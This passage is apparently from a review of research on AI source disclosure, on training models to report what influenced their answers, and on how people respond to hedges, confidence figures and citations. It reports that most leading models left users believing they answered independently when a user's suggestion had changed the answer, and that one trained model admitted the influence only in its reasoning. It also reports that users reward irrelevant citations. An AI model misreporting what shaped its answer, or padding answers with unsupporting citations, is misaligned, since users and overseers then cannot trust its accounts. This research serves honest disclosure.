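An assistant can also be asked whether an answer came from the document or its own knowledge. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (*Context or Knowledge*, 2026) studied how four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters arrive at their replies. Each model first read one sentence and answered a simple factual question, such as "What is the capital of France?"

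| Document | Answer | Reported source |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris. | Paris | Document |
| The capital of France is Tokyo. | Tokyo | Document |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Paris | Own knowledge |
| Snow melted slowly on the hills. | Paris | Own knowledge |

Afendulev and colleagues considered three explanations. The model might reread the document and compare it with the answer, check whether the answer is consistent with its memory, or use traces left from producing the answer. Such traces could exist because a model stores intermediate results for every token in a cache, which it uses when processing later tokens. The stored results for the word "Paris" depend on what the model read before it.

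The researchers tested the first explanation by removing or replacing the stored document after the model had answered but before they asked about the source. No report changed in any of the four models, even though the models could quote the replacement document correctly.

They then took two runs with the same question and answer but different documents, and copied the stored question and answer from one run into the other. Every report changed to match the run that supplied the copy. The copying changed neither the wording of the answer nor the document in the model's context, so neither that document nor the answer's fit with the model's knowledge could have determined the report. When the documents were Wikipedia paragraphs instead of single sentences, 97–100% of reports matched the run that supplied the copy.

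In a third experiment, on the two smaller models, the researchers calculated the average difference between the stored results for supported and unsupported answers, then added or subtracted it. A large enough adjustment reversed 98.9–100% of the reports, compared with at most 1.1% for random adjustments of the same size. Making the adjustment while the model was still answering also changed which source it used, switching 51–71% of answers from the document to memory and 73–85% from memory to the document, despite instructions to do the opposite. The report therefore seems to draw on something that also helps select the answer, which is more than one would expect if the model were making up a plausible explanation afterwards.

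The 100% measures how completely the researchers could change a report, not how often reports are right, because they kept only the runs in which the model had given the expected answer and the expected report. When the document states that the capital of France is Paris, the expected report is "document", even though the model could have answered from memory. Afendulev and colleagues leave open whether the trace records that a relevant document was available, that the model used it, or both.

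### Training a model to report what changed its answer

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, ask whether a model would have given the same answer without a particular piece of information. They ask this instead of which source the model used because an experiment can answer it. They had each model answer a question with a user's suggestion present, then four times without it. They classed the suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when the suggestion was present but at most once without it. They classed it as not influential if the model gave that answer at least three times without the suggestion, or didn't give it when the suggestion was present. They left out the cases in between.

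Each model had to end its reply with a line naming any supplied information that its answer depended on, or "none". The table compares these lines with the experiment's results on 1,708 questions about trivia and common misconceptions. The last column gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of how often a model credits a suggestion that influenced its answer and how often it leaves out one that made no difference. A score of 0.50 is no better than guessing.

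| | Credits an influential suggestion | Credits one that made no difference | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 6% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 68% | 10% | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-14B, before training | 56% | 19% | 0.69 |
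| Qwen3-14B, after training | 74% | 12% | 0.81 |

None of the eleven leading models that Zhou and colleagues tested scored above 0.66. Most answered "none" almost every time, while GPT-5 mini credited the user about equally often whether or not the suggestion had made a difference. Suggestions rarely swayed the leading models. They changed Claude Opus 5.5's answer in only 126 cases, although the researchers asked each question with both a right and a wrong suggestion. In those cases, the model nearly always left the user believing that it had reached the answer independently.

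The CREDIT training method uses the same experiment to produce its examples. The researchers collected a model's replies, measured whether the supplied information had influenced them, and corrected only the final line to match the result. They then fine-tuned the model on the corrected replies. The examples covered user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and answers from another AI. On a smaller test of trivia questions, the training raised the balanced accuracy of four open models from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90.

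Those scores somewhat overstate the method's success, because a program that credits the user whenever the answer matches the suggestion would score 0.76–0.89 without any training. A harder test is to identify which of the matching answers the suggestion changed. On this test, balanced accuracy for three models rose from 0.49–0.68 to 0.74–0.82. This is a real improvement on a task users couldn't do alone, but the models still make many mistakes.

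Several simpler methods failed. Training Qwen3-8B on randomly shuffled labels left its balanced accuracy at 0.50, so practice with the format wasn't enough. Telling it to name only information that had changed its answer gave 0.51. Training it to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning gave 0.74 in the reasoning, but the final answer stayed at 0.50. A developer who monitors the reasoning could therefore see an admission that is missing from the answer the user reads.

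The skill transferred only partly to new kinds of information. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.51 to 0.75 for answers hidden in a question's metadata, which the training hadn't included, but barely changed for notes in the developer's instructions, from 0.62 to 0.63. A version trained only on user suggestions got worse at reporting its reliance on tool outputs, falling from 0.72 to 0.53, because it had learned to attribute its answers either to the user or to no source. With longer passages arguing for false answers to science questions, full training raised the score from 0.66 to 0.77–0.84. An assistant that works with uploaded policies would therefore need training examples that include such documents, and probably several other kinds.

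### What an assistant can honestly disclose

Current models don't reliably follow the disclosure rule unaided. When both the context and the model's memory contain the answer, there may also be no single correct reply. Zhou and colleagues' definition settles such cases by counting a document as influential only if it changed the answer. Under this definition, if a customer uploads a policy that confirms what the assistant would have told them anyway, the correct final line is "none", which the customer could easily take to mean that the assistant ignored the policy.

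It would be clearer to disclose two facts separately: what the document states, and whether the assistant would have answered differently without it. The customer can check the first by reading the document. The developer's software can estimate the second by asking the model again with the document removed, so nobody has to rely on the model's own explanation of its answer.

| Answer with the policy | Answer without it | What the assistant can say |
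|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30 days | "Your policy gives 30 days, which is also what I'd have said without it." |
| 30 days | 60 days | "Your policy gives 30 days. Without it, I'd have said 60." |
| 30 days | Declines | "Your policy gives 30 days. I couldn't have answered without it." |
| 60 days | 60 days | "I remember 60 days, but your policy gives 30." |

In the last row, the assistant gave the figure it remembered instead of the one in the policy, and a support check that compares numbers should catch the mistake before the customer sees "60 days". In the first row, the second answer adds some confirmation, because the model gave it without seeing the policy and could have given a different figure. It adds less if the model learned the figure from an old copy of the same policy.

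Asking again at least doubles the computation an answer takes, and an assistant with ten documents would need a separate run for each one tested. Removing documents one at a time can also mislead, because if two contain the same answer, removing either one changes nothing. A developer could reserve the extra runs for answers that would do serious harm if wrong. For the rest, the assistant can say what the policy states.

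## How readers respond to hedges and citations

If an assistant tells a customer "probably 30 days", the hedge is useful only if the customer acts differently, for example by checking the shop's website. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what a person does. A hedge can lower trust without changing reliance, so an experiment that measures only how much people say they trust an answer may miss whether they rely on it.

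### "I'm not sure, but..."

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, measured how readers respond to both hedges and citations. They had 404 people in the United States answer eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, and everyone could search the web. Three of the four groups also saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, with links to sources. Half of these answers were wrong. For two of these groups, the researchers added hedges to half of the answers at random, so hedging was unrelated to whether an answer was right.

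| | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with "I'm not sure, but..." | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with "It's not clear, but..." | 77.6% | 67.9% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced people's agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance. People without the AI did best, but only because the AI was wrong so often.

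Surprisingly, even randomly placed hedges helped, seemingly by making people more careful in general. The group that saw first-person hedges answered about 74% of questions correctly when the AI's answer had no hedge and 76% when it had one, compared with 64% for people who never saw a hedge. These estimates come from separate statistical models, so the comparison is rough. The group that saw hedges was also less willing to use the system again.

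Hedging answers at random helps readers when half of the answers are wrong, but it can hurt them when most are right. In an exploratory analysis, a first-person hedge lowered people's accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right and raised it from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong. If those effects held for other systems, random first-person hedges would help only if the AI was right less than about 74% of the time. Impersonal hedges lowered accuracy by 11.7 points when the AI was right and raised it by 15.2 points when it was wrong, so the limit for them would be about 57%. If an assistant was right 90% of the time, random impersonal hedges would leave readers with about nine fewer correct answers per 100.

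Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a page of design guidance, cites this experiment to support first-person hedges. The page warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and need testing with a product's own users. One of its examples is "I am 60% confident that...", although the experiment tested only phrases without numbers.

### What readers infer from an explanation

Most answers don't come with a hedge, so readers judge them by their explanations. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well this works, using answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. Each of the 301 participants read the models' explanations for 40 answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

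Readers' estimates separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.59–0.60. The models' probabilities scored 0.75–0.78, so they contained useful information about likely mistakes that the models' explanations didn't convey.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. The explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and ranged from a bare statement to a long paragraph. People's confidence followed the wording, as it should. It also rose with length, although longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. An assistant that answers "probably 30 days" and then adds three paragraphs of reasoning may therefore undo the effect of "probably".

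Next, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings in which the hedge happened to fit the model's confidence, to simulate an assistant that hedges when it should. Readers' confidence then matched the models' accuracy more closely and separated right from wrong answers better. But the answers participants gave themselves on the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. When they rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. A hedge can make readers doubt an answer without giving them a better one. Hedges may have improved people's answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment because participants could search the web for a better answer. A customer who hears "probably 30 days, but check the returns page" can also look up the answer.

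An answer's opening phrase can greatly affect whether people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase. Some of the differences between near-synonyms may therefore be chance, but the gap between "I'm not sure" and the rest is far too large to be.

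### Hedges that appear everywhere

A hedge can fail because readers discount right answers along with wrong ones, as happened with the impersonal hedges. A hedge that appears on every answer can also fail because readers stop noticing it, and even those who notice it can't use it to tell which answers to doubt.

Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and a reader has time to check 25. Here are three ways the assistant could place the hedge "please check this".

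| | Hedged answers that are right | Unhedged answers that are right | Mistakes found in 25 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| On every answer | 80 of 100 (80%) | None to compare | 5 |
| On half of them at random | 40 of 50 (80%) | 40 of 50 (80%) | 5 |
| On 15 wrong answers and 10 right ones | 10 of 25 (40%) | 70 of 75 (93%) | 15 |

If an assistant hedges all 100 of its answers, a reader who expected 80% of them to be right will still expect that after seeing the hedges. Checking 25 answers at random would find five of the 20 mistakes on average. If the assistant hedges only 25 answers, 15 wrong and ten right, checking those finds 15 mistakes with the same effort.

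A universal warning could still help readers who think the assistant is right 95% of the time by lowering their expectations towards 80%, but it can only correct their average confidence.

There is less direct evidence that people come to ignore frequent hedges. Kim and colleagues' experiment took about 20 minutes, and they acknowledge that people may behave differently with repeated use. To measure this properly, researchers would need to follow the same users for weeks.

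### Percentages, diagrams and coloured words

More recent experiments have tested displays that software could add to an answer. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty display. Another saw a bar showing the uncertainty of the whole answer, a third saw a diagram of the reasoning with an uncertainty figure for each step, and the fourth saw each word shaded according to its token probability.

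None of the displays significantly changed how many questions people answered correctly. People got 65.7% right without a display and 61.7–64.8% with one. Shading the words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, the opposite of a warning's intended effect. The diagram left agreement unchanged but reduced checking. By the study's estimates, people opened a link on 31.8% of questions with the diagram and 55.7% without it, and they also searched the web less. Apparently, a detailed account of an answer's uncertainty can feel like a substitute for checking the answer.

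The experiment can't show that the level of detail caused these differences, because each display also used a different kind of picture, and the shading used a different source of uncertainty. Villavicencio and colleagues point out that the models' uncertainty estimates were often poor, and they chose not to select answers with good estimates. Better estimates might have helped. With only 48 people per group, the experiment could also have missed modest effects.

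*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, with 5,151 people. Each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, such as advice to water the plant every day. The answer came with a high or low confidence label, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, source icons with a sentence expressing confidence, or no added cue.

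Across the displays that expressed confidence, people rated the answers' accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 when confidence was high and 3.62 when it was low. The difference is about a sixth of a standard deviation, the same size as the difference in ratings between right and wrong answers, so a high-confidence display on a wrong answer could roughly cancel out people's suspicion of it. Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of display no longer affected their trust, which rose by about 0.5 points after a right answer and fell by 1.4 after a wrong one. People were rating a screenshot and didn't have to act on the answers.

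The effect may be weak partly because people disagree about what a confidence figure means. Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight people aged 16 to 29. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or the share that came from the cited source. One interviewee thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again.

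Misread percentages are a serious problem for an assistant that ties its confidence to its context. If a shop's policy isn't in the context and the assistant answers "30 days, 95% sure" from memory, some readers will assume that 95% of the answer came from a document. Explaining what the figure measures would help, but saying "I found no policy for this shop" avoids the ambiguity.

### Do people open the sources?

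People check sources less often than they say they do. In the experiment with medical questions, the groups with an AI opened a link on 31–35% of questions but reported using the linked sources on 64–72%. Some of the gap may come from people who honestly counted reading a link's title as using the source. One participant described accepting an answer when the title of a link agreed with it. A misleading title would fool a reader who did this, even if the page contradicted the answer. Having an AI answer also made people less likely to search for themselves. The researchers estimated that people searched the web on 93% of questions without the AI and 19% with it.

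This is a reason to be cautious about Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 American chatbot users. About 95% reported checking answers at least some of the time. Reading the AI's sources was one of the most common methods they reported, and asking the AI for a confidence level was one of the least common.

Sources help some readers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while citations were associated with less reliance on wrong ones. According to Warren and colleagues, people in that study who checked the sources became better at judging when to rely on the AI, but the sources also made people more confident. Readers therefore have to open the link to get the benefit, but may become more confident without opening it. Interviewees preferred excerpts to bare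 links because excerpts take less effort to check. For the jacket question, an assistant could quote the policy's line about returns beside its answer.

### More citations, more votes

If people seldom open the sources, an assistant could persuade them with citations that don't support its claims. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this on a website where users asked two anonymous AI systems with web search the same question and could vote for the better answer. They collected about 24,000 conversations and 12,652 votes in seven weeks.

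They analysed the votes with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a score and turns the difference between two scores into a chance of winning. They added features of the answers, such as the number of citations. If *d* is the total difference in favour of one answer, its chance of winning is

1/(1 + exp(−*d*)).

The coefficient for citations was 0.209, so a one-unit advantage in citations on the study's normalized scale raises an answer's chance of beating an otherwise equal one from 50% to about 55%. The coefficient for length was 0.334, so the same advantage in length raises the chance to about 58%.

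A language model then checked whether the cited pages supported the claims in around 800 conversations. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, corresponding to chances of 57.2% and 56.7%. Citations that contradicted their claims had no significant effect.

Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users don't distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations. The correlation they found is consistent with that but doesn't establish it. Answers with more irrelevant citations may also have been more thorough or better written, and a vote for an answer doesn't prove that the voter believed it. Many of the irrelevant citations were to pages that covered a related subject or differed subtly from the claim, so a voter could easily miss the mismatch even after opening them. An experiment that added irrelevant citations to otherwise identical answers would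 settle the question.

Whatever explains this finding, a developer who rewards a model for winning such votes will reward it almost as much for an irrelevant citation as for a good one. Separately checking whether citations support the claims they accompany would remove that incentive.

### Answers that change from day to day

A reader who sees a chatbot's answer once can't tell whether the chatbot would have given the same answer yesterday. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in 2026 by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, examines this problem. Full Fact's staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and manually assessed the repeated answers to 22 of the questions, on subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The criteria included consistency, which Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* defines as giving materially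 the same answer over time and when a question is worded differently. The criteria also included transparency, which covers whether a chatbot communicates uncertainty and names good sources.

Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. In a few cases, however, the answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer. Chatbots also sometimes presented outdated information as current and varied in how openly they attributed claims to sources.

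Suppose a shop's assistant answers a policy question with "30 days" from Monday to Saturday and "60 days" on Sunday, without hedging on any day. Sunday's customers have no reason to doubt the answer, but the developer could find the inconsistency by asking the same question repeatedly, then have the assistant hedge or search again. The shop might really have changed its policy on Sunday, so the developer also has to check what the assistant read each day.

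Full Fact also found that several chatbots gave a single answer to questions on which the rules differ between the four nations of the UK. Hedging such an answer with "probably" or a percentage wouldn't tell a reader in Scotland that the rule is England's. The assistant should say which nation its answer applies to or ask where the reader lives.

### Which presentations have been tested

Developers have tried marking the doubtful part of an answer to show readers what to check. Warren and colleagues cite one study in which highlighting text by its factuality made answers easier to check and raised trust, and another in which highlighting uncertain parts reduced overreliance but led people to reject more correct answers. The 2026 review describes a 400-person test of word highlighting, a permanent disclaimer and advice that only implied its answer. Each reduced overreliance in some cases,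 but they generally didn't make people better at relying on the AI when it was right and not when it was wrong. Some participants became more confident after a poor decision.

| Presentation | Tested on people? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A number ("85% confident") | Yes | Small effect on ratings in Warren and colleagues' experiment; no gain in accuracy from a bar in Villavicencio and colleagues' |
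| A phrase ("I'm not sure, but...") | Yes | Less reliance; more correct answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment, but not in Steyvers and colleagues' |
| Marked words or passages | Yes | Mixed; can increase agreement or cause people to reject right answers |
| A named source | Yes | Can reduce overreliance, but many people don't open it |
| A refusal with a reason ("I don't have this shop's policy") | Not in these experiments | Unknown |

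Warren and colleagues ran the closest test of a hedge tied to evidence. They combined source icons with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree" or a warning that few sources give the same instructions. People rated this combination highest for helping them judge an answer's accuracy, but the difference was significant only against the confidence bubble. The researchers assigned the sentences without regard to whether the answer was right, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond when such statements are reliable.

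None of these experiments compared "30 days, from your policy" with "30 days, from general knowledge", which is the distinction the disclosure rule depends on. Researchers could test both labels alongside a refusal and record what people do next. A customer told that the assistant doesn't have the shop's policy might open the shop's website or ask another chatbot that guesses. The value of refusing depends on how many customers do each.
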